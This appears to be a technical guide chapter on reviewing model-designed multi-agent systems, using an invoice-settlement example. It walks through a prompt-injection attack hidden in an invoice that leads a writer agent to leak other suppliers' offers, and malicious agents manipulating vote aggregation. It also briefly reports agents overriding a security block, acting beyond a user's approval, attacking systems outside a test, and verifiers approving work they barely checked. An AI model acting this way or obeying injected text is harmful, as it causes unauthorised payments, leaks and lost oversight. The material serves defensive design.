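| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts for no good reason | 2.2% |
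| | Failure to ask for clarification | An agent acts on unclear information | 6.8% |
| | Task derailment | The work drifts away from its goal | 7.4% |
| | Information withholding | An agent fails to pass on something important | 0.85% |
| | Ignored input | An agent disregards what another one told it | 1.9% |
| | Mismatch of reasoning and action | An agent reaches one conclusion and acts on another | 13.2% |
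| Task verification (23.5%) | Premature termination | Work ends before it is complete | 6.2% |
| | No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks some part of the result | 8.2% |
| | Incorrect verification | A check takes place but misses the error | 9.1% |

The six commonest modes account for about 70% of the failures. For the invoice system, they lead to these questions:

1. Step repetition: how does a reader in the second round learn what the company offered in the first?
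2. Mismatch of reasoning and action: does a program compare each ledger entry with the settlement that the checkers approved?
3. Unawareness of termination conditions: what ends each agent's work, and what ends the whole run?
4. Disobeying the task specification: if the company sets a maximum settlement, does that rule reach all 600 readers or only the planner?
5. Incorrect verification: what evidence does a checker compare the proposal with?
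6. No or incomplete verification: which of the company's requirements does no checker test?

The last two deserve particular attention because verifiers often checked only superficially, even when told to be thorough. In one case, agents in ChatDev, a simulated software company, approved a chess program because its code compiled, without testing it against the rules of chess. Changing the plan can help. On 32 programming tasks, clearer role descriptions raised ChatDev's success rate from 25.0% to 34.4%. The rate reached 40.6% when the agents had to keep revising until one of them confirmed that they had dealt with every review comment or they reached a maximum number of rounds. On a benchmark of short functions, the same loop raised the score only from 89.6% to 91.5%.

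The percentages are a poor forecast for a new system. They come from systems that people designed, using GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeLlama, all released by early 2025. They also varied widely between systems. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that nobody can tell from a specification alone which of the 14 modes a system is most likely to show.

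These failure modes still occur with newer models. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the taxonomy to Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B, and step repetition was still the most common failure for all three. Incorrect verification best distinguished failed runs from successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, it occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones.

Shekkizhar and colleagues tested still newer models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6, and identified 20 failure modes. Their agents had separate documents and sometimes opposing interests, so not all of these apply within a single company, but several do. Lead agents submitted their work while requests to other agents were still unanswered. Agents dropped conditions such as price ceilings when passing instructions to one another. No agent in any of the runs went back to a source to check another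 agent's factual claim. If the company wants checkers to open the invoice themselves, the plan has to require it.

### Combining several answers

The invoice system also needs an aggregation rule, which turns several agents' answers into one. A vote works well for answers that a program can compare, such as "approve" and "reject". The plan must specify how many votes decide the outcome and what happens when a vote is missing. A model can combine long texts into a summary, but it may drop an objection or give too much weight to a persuasive answer. Selection by similarity keeps one agent's answer unchanged. A program converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then picks the answer whose numbers are closest to the rest.

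These rules differ most when some agents are malicious, for example because an outside party supplied them. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026), a study from Duke University, tested five existing rules on groups of ten agents, two of them malicious. The rules relied on summaries, confidence scores or scores from other models. The malicious agents could manipulate all five, and they succeeded in most tasks under the conditions most favourable to the attacker.

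The researchers propose a rule called SecMAS, which selects the answer most similar to a large enough set of the others. It reduced the attackers' success to almost zero. They also prove that, with high probability, the selected answer is close in meaning to the correct one. The proof assumes that most agents are honest and that honest agents usually give answers close to the correct one. The operator must also choose how many malicious agents to allow for. When the researchers allowed for one and there were two, the protection failed.

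The rule would not suit the three checkers. With *m* answers and up to *f* malicious agents, it compares each answer with its *m* − *f* − 2 closest neighbours. With three answers and one malicious agent, there are no neighbours to compare. Similarity in meaning is also a poor way to check whether amounts of money match, because offers of $1,480 and $14,800 may be worded almost identically. A program should compare the amounts directly.

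An honest majority is also hard to guarantee when every agent reads the same message. A supplier's email might contain a prompt injection, which is text that an agent wrongly follows as an instruction. If it misleads one checker, it may well mislead the other two, and then all three will vote the same way.

The script should enforce the result of whatever rule the plan uses. In one software-release test by Shekkizhar and colleagues, a security agent marked a malicious package as blocked, but the agent in charge of the release shipped it anyway.

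### Are the three checkers independent?

Three checkers are worth more than one only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven model families. Each model judged how the sentences in 1,000 pairs relate to each other, and Kohli compared its answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is roughly:

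```
effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)
```

Here *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. Kohli found an *r* of 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Some of these errors may be matters of opinion, because Kohli deliberately included pairs on which people disagree. But the panel was also worth only 2 to 2.5 independent votes on three other sets of questions, and more sophisticated methods of combining the votes hardly helped.

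At the same correlation, three checkers would be worth 1.7 votes. The invoice checkers probably do worse, since they share a model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. Using a different kind of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and specialised decision models tended to be wrong on the same cases.

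The checkers also share a source if they see only the reader's proposal. If the reader overlooked an email, all three will miss it. Giving them different evidence and different jobs would be better. One could compare the proposal with the contract and another with the delivery records, while an ordinary program recalculates the amount.

### How likely is it that an error gets through?

Even good checkers will miss an error if there are enough invoices. Most of the wrong settlements in the earlier comparison may be small, so we count only serious errors here, such as paying an invoice twice. Let *p* be the chance that a reader's proposal contains a serious error, *d* the share of these errors that the checkers catch, and *n* the number of invoices.

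1. The chance that an invoice has an error and the checkers miss it is *p*(1 − *d*).
2. The chance that an invoice has no surviving error is therefore 1 − *p*(1 − *d*).
3. If the invoices are independent, the chance that none of them has a surviving error is this number multiplied by itself *n* times.
4. The chance of at least one surviving error is whatever remains:

```
1 − (1 − p(1 − d))^n
```

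Suppose *p* is 2%. Without checkers, the company should expect 12 serious errors in 600 invoices, and at least one is nearly certain. If the checkers catch 95% of serious errors, the expected number falls to 0.6, but the chance of at least one is still about 45%. To bring that chance down to 5%, they would have to catch about 99.6% of them.

The value of *d* depends on the aggregation rule and on how independent the checkers are. Suppose each checker catches 63% of serious errors:

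| Checkers and rule | Share caught | Expected surviving errors | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checkers | 0% | 12 | Over 99.9% |
| Three independent checkers, one objection blocks | 95% | 0.6 | 45% |
| Three independent checkers, two objections block | 69% | 3.7 | 98% |
| Three checkers that always make the same mistakes | 63% | 4.4 | 99% |

Blocking on one objection catches the most errors, but it also holds up more sound settlement proposals. If each checker wrongly objects to 5% of the 588 sound proposals, independently of the others, about 84 would go to staff, compared with about four if blocking required two objections. The operator should measure *d* for all three checkers together, using real mistakes by the readers, because multiplying the checkers' separate miss rates assumes that they miss errors independently.

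The formula also assumes that errors on different invoices are independent, which is doubtful when 600 readers share one model and one prompt. Suppose there is a 1% chance that all the readers and checkers misunderstand one supplier's discount terms, which affect 60 invoices. The expected number of surviving errors is again 0.6, but the chance of any surviving is 1% instead of 45%, and if any survive, all 60 do. A small trial without any of this supplier's invoices would not reveal the problem.

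## Reviewing the generated code and prompts

Once the plan holds together on paper, a reviewer has to check that the generated files carry it out and find out what else they do. A sensible order is:

1. Match the code to the approved plan.
2. Run static checks, which analyse code without running it.
3. Read the control flow (the loops, branches and retries) and work out what happens when an agent returns nothing.
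4. Read every prompt and tool configuration as if it were code.
5. Look for outside software, secrets, outbound calls and any code that the system will write during the run.

### Matching the code to the plan

Pandey, in *Why AI-Generated Code Is Easy but Engineering Trust Is Hard*, describes how a team at Salesforce uses a compliance matrix, a table that links each requirement to the code that implements it and to a test. For the invoice system, it might begin like this:

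| Requirement in the plan | Where to find it in the code | Test |
|---|---|---|
| At most three rounds | The loop's condition | A dispute that never closes |
| A missing verdict blocks a settlement | The code that counts the votes | One checker that crashes |
| No offer above the invoiced amount | The program that makes ledger entries | An offer one dollar too high |
| An outcome for all 600 invoices | The final count | Three readers that return nothing |

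The reviewer then traces each function, prompt and tool back to the requirement it serves, to find any that nobody asked for.

Tests can pass even when the model has misread a requirement. Suppose the model takes "settled" to mean that the company has sent an offer, when it should mean that the supplier has accepted one. The model will write code and tests that agree with each other, and the system will close disputes too early. Someone who knows the business should read the expected result of each test. The Salesforce team makes its agents list their assumptions and open questions before they write any code. The agents look up whatever the existing code and documents can answer, and people decide the rest. On one feature with more than 4,500 passing tests, only one question reached a person, and the answer contradicted an assumption in the agents' draft specification.

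### Static checks

A compiler finds code that can't run, a linter finds suspicious constructions, and a type checker finds values of the wrong kind, such as text where the program expects an amount. These checks take seconds and need no model. Security scanners look for dangerous patterns, but someone has to check their reports. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026), only 65% of reports from the scanner Semgrep and 61% of those from CodeQL matched the correct labels.

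Static checks can't tell whether a program does the right thing. The faulty invoice script further below would probably pass all of them.

### The audit script, line by line

The login-check script in Anthropic's manual is short and looks finished, which makes it a good exercise in reading control flow.

| Code | What it does | What a reviewer should notice |
|---|---|---|
| `export const meta = { … }` | Names and describes the script | The description has no effect on what the agents do |
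| `const found = await agent('List every .ts file …')` | Starts one agent to list the files | Nothing compares its list with the actual folder, and it leaves out files of any other type |
| `schema: { … required: ['files'] … }` | Requires a list of file names | An empty list meets this requirement |
| `const audits = await pipeline(found.files, file => …)` | Starts one agent per file | A failed agent leaves a null, meaning "no value", in its place |
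| `` agent(`Audit ${file} …`, { label: file }) `` | Gives each agent its prompt | The prompt doesn't forbid changes to the file, and the answer has no fixed format |
| `return audits.filter(Boolean)` | Returns the results that are not empty | Failed audits disappear |

The last line filters the results with `Boolean`, which keeps written reports and removes nulls. An auditor leaves a null if the user stops it, if it hits an error it can't recover from, or if it stalls on all six attempts. Suppose the first agent lists 50 files and three auditors fail. The script returns 47 reports, and if all of them are clean, the result looks like a clean audit of the whole website. Removing the nulls also shifts later reports up the list, so a report's position no longer shows which file it covers. The three missing files may well be the longest or most complicated ones, because those seem most likely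 to stall an agent.

The script waits directly for the agent that lists the files, so if that agent stalls on every attempt, the whole run ends with an error. But if the agent looks in the wrong folder and returns an empty list, the script audits nothing and reports no problems.

Two lines can replace the last one:

```javascript
const failed = found.files.filter((file, i) => !audits[i])
return { listed: found.files.length, failed, reports: audits }
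```

The result now lists the three failed files, and the reader can check that 47 reports and 3 failures add up to 50. An ordinary program should also count the files in the folder to check the first agent's list.

### Three faults in an invoice script

The following fragment has the same style. A full round of the invoice system exceeds Claude Code's limit of 1,000 agents, so the fragment is for another runtime, in which the script can also call ordinary programs. One of these programs, `openDisputes`, replaces the planner with a database query. For each dispute, `readAndCheck` starts the reader and then the three checkers.

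```javascript
let open = await openDisputes(invoices)

while (open.length > 0) {                            // fault 1
  const results = await pipeline(open, readAndCheck)
  const approved = results.filter(isApproved)        // fault 2

  let receipt = await agent(writerPrompt(approved))
  if (!receipt) {
    receipt = await agent(writerPrompt(approved))    // fault 3
  }
  open = await openDisputes(invoices)
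}

return 'All disputes settled'
```

1. The loop has no limit, as in the model's outline.
2. The filter drops failures. If a reader crashes, its dispute leaves no trace in the results but stays open, so the next round starts another reader for it. If that reader crashes every time, the loop never ends and nobody learns why.
3. The retry can send emails twice. If the writer fails after 300 emails, the second call starts again with the full list, and 300 offers go out a second time.

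This version corrects them:

```javascript
const outcome = {}

for (let round = 1; round <= 3; round++) {
  const open = await openDisputes(invoices)
  const results = await pipeline(open, readAndCheck)

  for (const [i, dispute] of open.entries()) {
    const result = results[i]
    if (!result) {
      outcome[dispute.id] = 'failed'
    } else if (!isApproved(result)) {
      outcome[dispute.id] = await referToStaff(dispute)
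    } else {
      const key = dispute.id + '-' + dispute.offerNumber
      outcome[dispute.id] = await settleOnce(result, key)
    }
  }
  await waitForReplies()
}

return reconcile(invoices, outcome)
```

The loop stops after three rounds, and `openDisputes` now leaves out disputes that are with a supplier or staff. Every dispute, including the failed ones, gets an outcome. At the end, `reconcile` passes any remaining open disputes to staff and raises an error unless the outcomes account for all 600 invoices.

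An ordinary program, `settleOnce`, replaces the writer and uses the invoice and offer numbers as an idempotency key, so a repeated call sends nothing. It saves the offer under this key before it changes the ledger or sends the email. Otherwise, a second reader might propose a different amount, and the ledger wouldn't match the email. If the program can't determine whether an email was sent, it refers the dispute to staff.

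Deleting the retry would not have been enough, because the runtime may also retry agents. Claude Code restarts a stalled agent up to five times with the same prompt. Each new attempt has no record of the earlier ones, but any changes they made remain. Relaunching a failed run repeats the failed agent and every agent that started after it, even those that finished. If a single reader failed, a writer that had already emailed every supplier could therefore run again.

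### Reading prompts and tool configurations

Scripts often assemble prompts from pieces, so the reviewer should read each one in full with sample data filled in. A harmless-looking template may place a supplier's entire email next to the company's own instructions. These questions help:

- Does the prompt include every rule that this agent needs, such as the maximum settlement?
- What should the agent do if a document is missing or a tool fails? "Keep trying until it works" is an unbounded loop, even though it contains no code.
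- Does the prompt contradict the agent's contract or another agent's prompt?
- Which parts of the text come from outside the company?

An agent that has the tool to do something may do it even if its prompt forbids it, so the reviewer should compare the prompt's prohibitions with the agent's tool list. In one of Xu and Tai's traces, an agent that audits finished code must not change any of it, yet its specification gives it a tool for generating files.

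The configuration also affects which model each agent uses. In Claude Code, an agent runs on the session's model unless something assigns it another, and the runtime substitutes a different model if the organisation has blocked the one requested. A design that relies on three different models as checkers could therefore end up using the same model for all three.

### Outside software, secrets and outbound calls

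The reviewer should list every software package that the system loads, check that each is the intended one, and pin its version so that it can't change between the review and the run. The reviewer must also search the prompts, because some packages may not appear in the code. For example, scripts in Claude Code can't load libraries, so Anthropic advises putting work that needs one into an agent's task.

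Passwords and access keys don't belong in code, prompts or logs. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of agent-written code that stored keys in plain text. The reviewer should also list every address the system can send data to. The invoice system needs to reach the ledger, the email service and the model provider. Addresses that the code takes from outside text, such as a link in a supplier's message, need particular care because an attacker could use them to make the system fetch the company's internal pages.

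Some code doesn't exist yet during the review. An agent with a shell can write a program and run it immediately, and some systems repair their own workflows. The reviewer can find the places where this may happen and ask whether the task needs this ability. If it does, the company has to rely on limits enforced outside the agents.

### Two pipelines that test what they generate

Some generators carry out part of this review themselves. Gilemkhanov, Potemkin and colleagues (2026), in *FEDOT.MAS*, describe one with seven stages:

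1. A planning agent sets out the roles, tools and flow of data.
2. A coding agent turns the plan into Python, using four templates.
3. A compiler, a linter and a type checker examine the code. A debugging agent patches the faulty lines, up to 10 times.
4. The system saves the code and records its version.
5. It runs the workflow for up to 600 seconds.
6. It checks the results for errors that only a run can reveal, such as a wrong assumption about a file's format, and makes up to three rounds of repairs.
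7. A model judges whether the answer is complete and the run efficient. A poor result sends the system back to write new code.

The order saves money because cheap checks catch simple errors before any agent runs. On GAIA, the set of 165 research tasks, the system scored 49.0% on the easiest level, 24.4% on the middle one and 15.4% on the hardest, or about 31% overall. An earlier generator, MAS-GPT, scored 32.1%, 19.8% and 11.6%. These tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a newer model would probably do better. Gilemkhanov and colleagues don't report how many of the failed tasks had code that passed every check. Even so, a system with two repair loops failed more than two thirds of the tasks, so an operator shouldn't assume that a workflow works because it passed validation. The fifth stage also needs attention because the workflow runs before anyone has read it, and with the invoice system's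 real tools it could email suppliers.

Before the first run, Xu and Tai's system compares each agent's simulated answers with the agent's contract and with lists of required and forbidden behaviour. If an agent fails, the system rewrites code that departs from the specification, repeats the search if outside information is missing, or revises the plan if the contract itself is wrong. Each agent gets up to three passes, and an operator should find out what happens to one that fails all three.

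The system also traces errors during the run to the agent responsible. Suppose a function should test whether two numbers are less than a given distance apart, but the code tests for "less than or equal". If the agent that analysed the request never mentioned this distinction, the system reruns that agent. If the analysis was right and the coding agent ignored it, the system reruns only the coding agent.

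To see what each part contributes, Xu and Tai removed one at a time and measured the score on DROP, a reading-comprehension test, with GPT-4o mini:

| Part removed | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7 | |
| Analysis of the request | 80.3 | −2.4 |
| Planning | 79.2 | −3.5 |
| Search for outside information | 77.2 | −5.5 |
| Verification | 75.6 | −7.1 |

Verification made the largest difference, which is a good reason to want it in a generator. But each score comes from a single run on one benchmark, so the smaller differences could be luck. The test also measured only correct answers, not how often verification catches a dangerous action.

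### How often is model-written code flawed?

Wu and colleagues built 450 programming tasks from 150 real security flaws. Each task describes only what the program should do, and hidden tests check whether it works and whether a known attack succeeds. Six agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but the best agent, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure for only 25.1%. These results show that working code can easily be insecure. The share of insecure code in ordinary projects is probably lower, because the researchers chose hard cases that all contained a known trap.

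In one task, Kimi K3 wrote a component that imports uploaded archives. It also wrote 33 checks, used them to find and fix a bug, and passed all 14 hidden tests of whether the program worked. But it failed all four security tests because its code read the uploaded data with a standard function that also executes instructions hidden in the file. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a safe version of the function.

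The agents did best on memory errors, where 34.3% of attempts were both working and secure. They did worst on restrictions that the request left unstated. Only 2.4% of attempts met both criteria on tasks where the program had to refuse requests to certain addresses, and 0.7% did where it had to withhold certain data. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code, three of four models improved by 15.6 to 21.5 percentage points, but these two weaknesses remained. The invoice system's plan should therefore state which supplier may see which information.

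*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of code changes at one company, provides some evidence on the other side. Within a week of an AI-written change, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix than after other changes. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so these authors seem simply to have been busier. The study linked fixes to earlier changes only loosely, and it couldn't count bugs that nobody had noticed.

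### How much do reviewers catch?

The best review agents now find most known bugs in public code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 1,000 past changes to open-source projects, each containing a bug that people had confirmed. Claude Opus 5 identified the bug in its first five comments in 71.9% of cases, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier. On private code from one large company, performance fell by up to 25.5%, partly because more of the bugs there depended on knowledge of the wider project. Agents that missed the bug had usually opened the right file. Across all runs, 95.6% opened the faulty file, 80.2% commented on it, and 56.2% identified the bug.

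In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) report a much lower figure of about one third for the best systems they tested. They used older models, simpler review methods and a different set of bugs. They also found that useful comments are a poor sign of a good reviewer. Their judges rated 78.0% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist as useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known bugs.

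Reviewers can also reject good code. In an experiment described in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), twelve models reviewed pairs of correct and faulty hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. According to *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), more detailed prompts can make such false alarms worse. Yet Yang and colleagues found that prompts asking for a more comprehensive review improved detection by up to 5.8%. An operator who changes the reviewer's prompt should therefore measure both detection and false alarms.

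A model's repairs also need a fresh review. *SecProbe* (2026) gave agents 353 tasks with security flaws, and no configuration fully repaired the code in more than 30% of runs.

Human reviewers also missed about half of the bugs in Yang and colleagues' collection, which were found only after the reviewers had approved the change. Together, the original reviewers and the best agent would have caught 82.1% of the bugs. People were better at noticing code that would be hard to maintain, and agents were better at catching severe bugs. However, a model's comments can distract a human reviewer. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers who received model-written reviews found more minor problems but no more serious ones, and saved no time. It may help if the person reads the script before seeing the model's comments.

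Much generated code gets no human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated changes proposed on GitHub received no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing for the rest. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that human reviewers of open-source AI projects are writing fewer comments per thousand lines of code.

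### When the reviewer shares the designer's blind spots

A model that misreads a requirement when designing the invoice system may misread it again when reviewing the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewer without a specification can only check code against itself. In its small experiments, Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a leap-year error, in every run. Detection of bugs that depended on the rules of a particular field ranged from 0% to 100%, even when a panel of models from several developers reviewed the code. Comments in the code can also mislead every reviewer in the same way. In one case from Yang and colleagues, all the models accepted a faulty condition because a comment and the description of the change both stated the intended behavior.

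The obvious remedy is to use a different model, and some evidence supports it. At least one of Wu and colleagues' six models wrote working, secure code for 44.0% of the tasks, while the best single model did so for only 25.1%, so the models don't all have the same weaknesses. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs and documents written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Opus found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may simply be the better reviewer.

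Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tried every pairing of two models on 116 programming problems. The reviewer could rewrite the program but not run it. The table gives the share of correct programs:

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

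GPT-5.5 fixed three of Claude's programs and broke 13 that had worked. A reviewer for the invoice system should therefore report problems and not change the code. Yang and colleagues also found no benefit from mixing models. Of the bugs that people had caught before accepting the change, three reviews by different models found 66.8%, and three by the same model found 68.0%. An operator should measure whether mixing models helps, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends.

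Giving a reviewer different evidence may help more than using a different model. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) cites an experiment in which a panel of different models approved 62.9% of risky proposals when all of them read the same evidence, and 22.9% when they had independent sources.

Running the code can provide independent evidence, as long as someone other than the designing model decides what the correct result is. In Yang and colleagues' study, review agents spent only 8% of their turns running code, although Claude Opus 5 found a few bugs that way that other models missed. For the invoice script, an ordinary test program could replace the agents with stand-ins that crash or return nothing, then count the outcomes and the emails. If a model has to weigh the evidence, the company could copy a rule from Pandey's team, whose judging agent may change a pass to a fail but never a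 fail to a pass.

The company can also test its reviewers by giving them code with known defects, as Pereira and colleagues recommend. It could use the faulty invoice script, with the comments that mark the faults removed. It could also include the corrected version to see how often each reviewer objects to sound code.

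## Setting each agent's permissions

Reviewers miss some faults, so the operator also has to limit the damage a faulty or misled agent can do. The basic rule is least privilege, which gives each agent only the access its step needs. Applying this rule to a group of agents means giving each one a separate identity and credentials that soon expire, assigning reading and writing to different agents, and running permission checks outside the model.

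The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber agencies in five countries, includes an invented example of what can happen otherwise. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks this access only once, at the start. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. These actions appear in the logs as the work of a trusted agent, which delays discovery. In this pattern, which security engineers call a confused deputy, someone with little access gets a trusted program with more access to act for them.

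### Identities and credentials

An agent proves its identity to a service with a credential, such as a password or an access token. The quickest way to get a generated system working is to give every agent the same company key. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that anyone who obtains such a key can use it, that it gives access to large parts of a service, and that people often leave it unprotected in configuration files and logs. If the 600 readers and the writer all used one account, the ledger's log also couldn't show which of them had changed a balance.

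Each agent should therefore have its own identity and a credential limited to its current job. For one reader, the credential could look like this:

```
agent        reader for invoice 417, attempt 1
may read     the files and ledger record of invoice 417
may change   nothing
expires      after 15 minutes, or when the reader finishes
started by   the accounts team's run of 3 December
```

A program outside the agents issues the credential. If the runtime restarts a stalled reader, the new attempt gets a new credential. If one reader handles all of a supplier's disputes, its credential covers only that supplier's files.

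The model should never see the credential. If the program that carries out the reader's tool calls holds the credential instead, text in an invoice can't trick the model into revealing it. Services can also require the caller to prove that it holds a matching secret key, which makes a stolen token much less useful. NIST says standards for this already exist.

*Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, proposes tying each agent's identity to facts that a service can verify, such as a signature of the agent's current code and model. The service checks these facts at every critical operation. This would suit architectures proposed by a model, because some of them rewrite their own prompts or code during a run. A rewritten agent would no longer match its identity, so the service could refuse it access until someone approved the new version.

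### Enforcing permissions outside the model

Telling an agent not to do something helps. In an August 2026 report on an incident in its research systems, OpenAI describes preliminary experiments on how often a model attacks systems outside its task during a hacking test. With the instructions and software of the company's coding product, the rate could fall to less than 1% of what it was with simpler research prompts. But in a large system, rare failures will still happen. If agents ignored a prohibition in one call in a thousand, they would do so two or three times in the 2,402 calls of a full round of the invoice system.

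The service that holds the data therefore has to enforce the limits. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) pointed to a news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes outside the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the removal. The user had not approved these changes, but the booking system evidently accepted them. A system that let each customer change only their own bookings would have stopped the removal, whatever the assistant was trying to do.

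The service should check every request, because a permission can go out of date. In another example from the joint guidance, a customer-support agent keeps relying on permission decisions made when it started, so an attacker who takes over one of its components can use sensitive account functions that should have required a fresh check. Before each change, the invoice company's ledger service could check that the credential is still valid, the invoice is one of the 600 and the dispute is still open.

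### A permission table for the invoice system

The operator can write down what each agent's step requires, then compare this with the access in the generated configuration. For the four roles that the model proposed, the minimum is:

| Agent | Invoices and supplier messages | Ledger | Email | Internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | None | Read the list of open disputes | None | None |
| Reader | Read the files for its own dispute | Read that invoice's record | None | None |
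| Checker | Read the files for the same dispute | Read that invoice's record | None | None |
| Writer | None | Record approved settlements | Send to suppliers | None |

The readers don't need access to a mailbox, because a program can give them copies of the relevant messages. The runtime has to connect to the model provider, but no agent needs a tool that opens web pages. If the configuration gives an agent a permission that isn't in this table, the operator should remove it or ask for a reason.

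The Australian Signals Directorate recommends a similar division, with separate roles for coordinating, reading and acting. Here, the reader handles text from suppliers but can't change or send anything. The writer can change and send things but never opens a supplier's document, so each row looks safe by itself.

### Tracing an injection to the writer

The rows are not separate, though, because the reader's output becomes part of the writer's input. An agent's combined reach is its own access plus the access of every agent that its messages can influence, directly or through others. The operator can trace it on the message graph:

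1. Mark every place where outsiders can put text, such as invoices and emails.
2. Follow the arrows from there and mark every agent and record that the text could reach.
3. List everything that the marked agents can change or send.
4. Do the same for confidential information, following the arrows from where the company stores it to every way out.

Suppose that a supplier's invoice contains a prompt injection in its small print. It states that the finance director has already approved payment in full, and asks for the confirmation email to include the company's offers to other suppliers. This could happen:

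1. The reader accepts the statement as fact. It proposes full payment and adds the request as a note for the writer.
2. The three checkers open the same invoice and find that it supports the proposal. They were asked about the amount, so none of them mentions the note.
3. The script passes the approved proposal to the writer, including the note.
4. The writer's prompt contains every settlement approved in that round, so it has the other offers at hand. It records the payment and emails the list to the supplier.

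The supplier used the writer as a confused deputy. No agent exceeded its permissions, so the permission checks on the ledger and email services would not have blocked the requests.

The injection can also spread. If the writer copies the note into the ledger, the planner may read it at the start of the next round and pass it on to the readers. A document that reached five agents in the first round (one reader, three checkers and the writer) could then influence every agent in the system.

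Combined reach describes the worst case. A capable model may well recognise and ignore the injection, but anyone who sends the company an invoice can try again with different wording.

### Closing the path

Filters can catch some injections before an agent reads them, but the Australian Signals Directorate expects input controls to solve only part of the problem. A more dependable approach is to restrict what messages can contain so that they can't carry an instruction.

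| From | To | In the model's design | In the changed design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Checkers | A proposal in free text | Invoice number, status, amount, record version and document numbers |
| Reader | Writer | The same free text | The same fields, sent to an ordinary program |
| Writer | Supplier | Any text, to any address | A standard letter, to the address in the company's own records |
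| Ledger | Next round | Whole records, including notes | Invoice numbers and amounts of open disputes |

The ordinary program is `settleOnce`, which already replaced the writer in the corrected script. It handles one settlement at a time and doesn't interpret text, so it can't follow instructions in a note. If the letter has to explain the offer, the reader can choose a reason from a fixed list.

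Another program should reject any output that doesn't fit the contract, including output with extra fields. Even a harmless-looking field can carry text. The evidence field, for example, should contain document numbers that the company assigned, not file names, which suppliers choose.

Some disputes may need their own letter. An agent that can see only that dispute and can't send anything could draft the letter for a member of staff to read and send. The agent couldn't reveal offers made to other suppliers because it wouldn't have access to them.

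These changes stop an instruction from reaching the ledger or the email account, but a false claim can still get through as a number. If the reader accepts a claim that the finance director approved full payment, `settleOnce` would pay the full amount. A checker with access to the contract or delivery records may catch the error. For large amounts, a person should confirm the settlement.

Confirmation becomes less useful when it is requested too often. NIST compares the problem to an attack in which someone sends a user login requests until the user accepts one without thinking. If each settlement takes three minutes to check, confirming all 600 would take 30 hours, and staff would probably stop reading carefully long before the end. If staff confirmed settlements only for suppliers who would receive more than $5,000 in total, and those suppliers accounted for 60 of the disputes, the checks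 would take three hours. Applying the threshold to each supplier's total stops suppliers from avoiding it by splitting a large claim into small invoices.

The program must apply this threshold itself. If an agent decided when to ask for approval, an attacker could use the injection to tell it that none was needed. Staff should also see the original documents and the ledger record, because an agent's summary might repeat the false claim.

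The Australian Signals Directorate suggests having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and adding a human approver when the stakes are high. Approval by agents is weak protection here because all three checkers read the same invoice.

### Permissions that agents inherit

Even if the operator restricts every agent in the design, the agents may have more access when the system runs, because they inherit permissions from whoever starts it. According to Anthropic, the agents in a Claude Code workflow use the session's permission rules. The same script can therefore do more in an administrator's session than in an accounts clerk's.

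Anthropic suggests updating the session's allow rules before a long run to include the tools the agents need, so that the run isn't interrupted. But these rules apply to the whole session rather than to one agent. If the company allows the email tool for the writer agent, any reader agent that has the tool may also be able to send email without asking. The operator should check both the session's rules and each agent's own list of tools.

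Claude Code also has an auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agents' actions. The classifier doesn't treat a prompt that the script passes to an agent as a request from the user, because Claude Code marks it as text that the script computed. Such a prompt may contain a supplier's entire message, so a sentence in an invoice could otherwise seem to authorise a payment. That sentence is still in the prompt, however, and can still mislead the agent.

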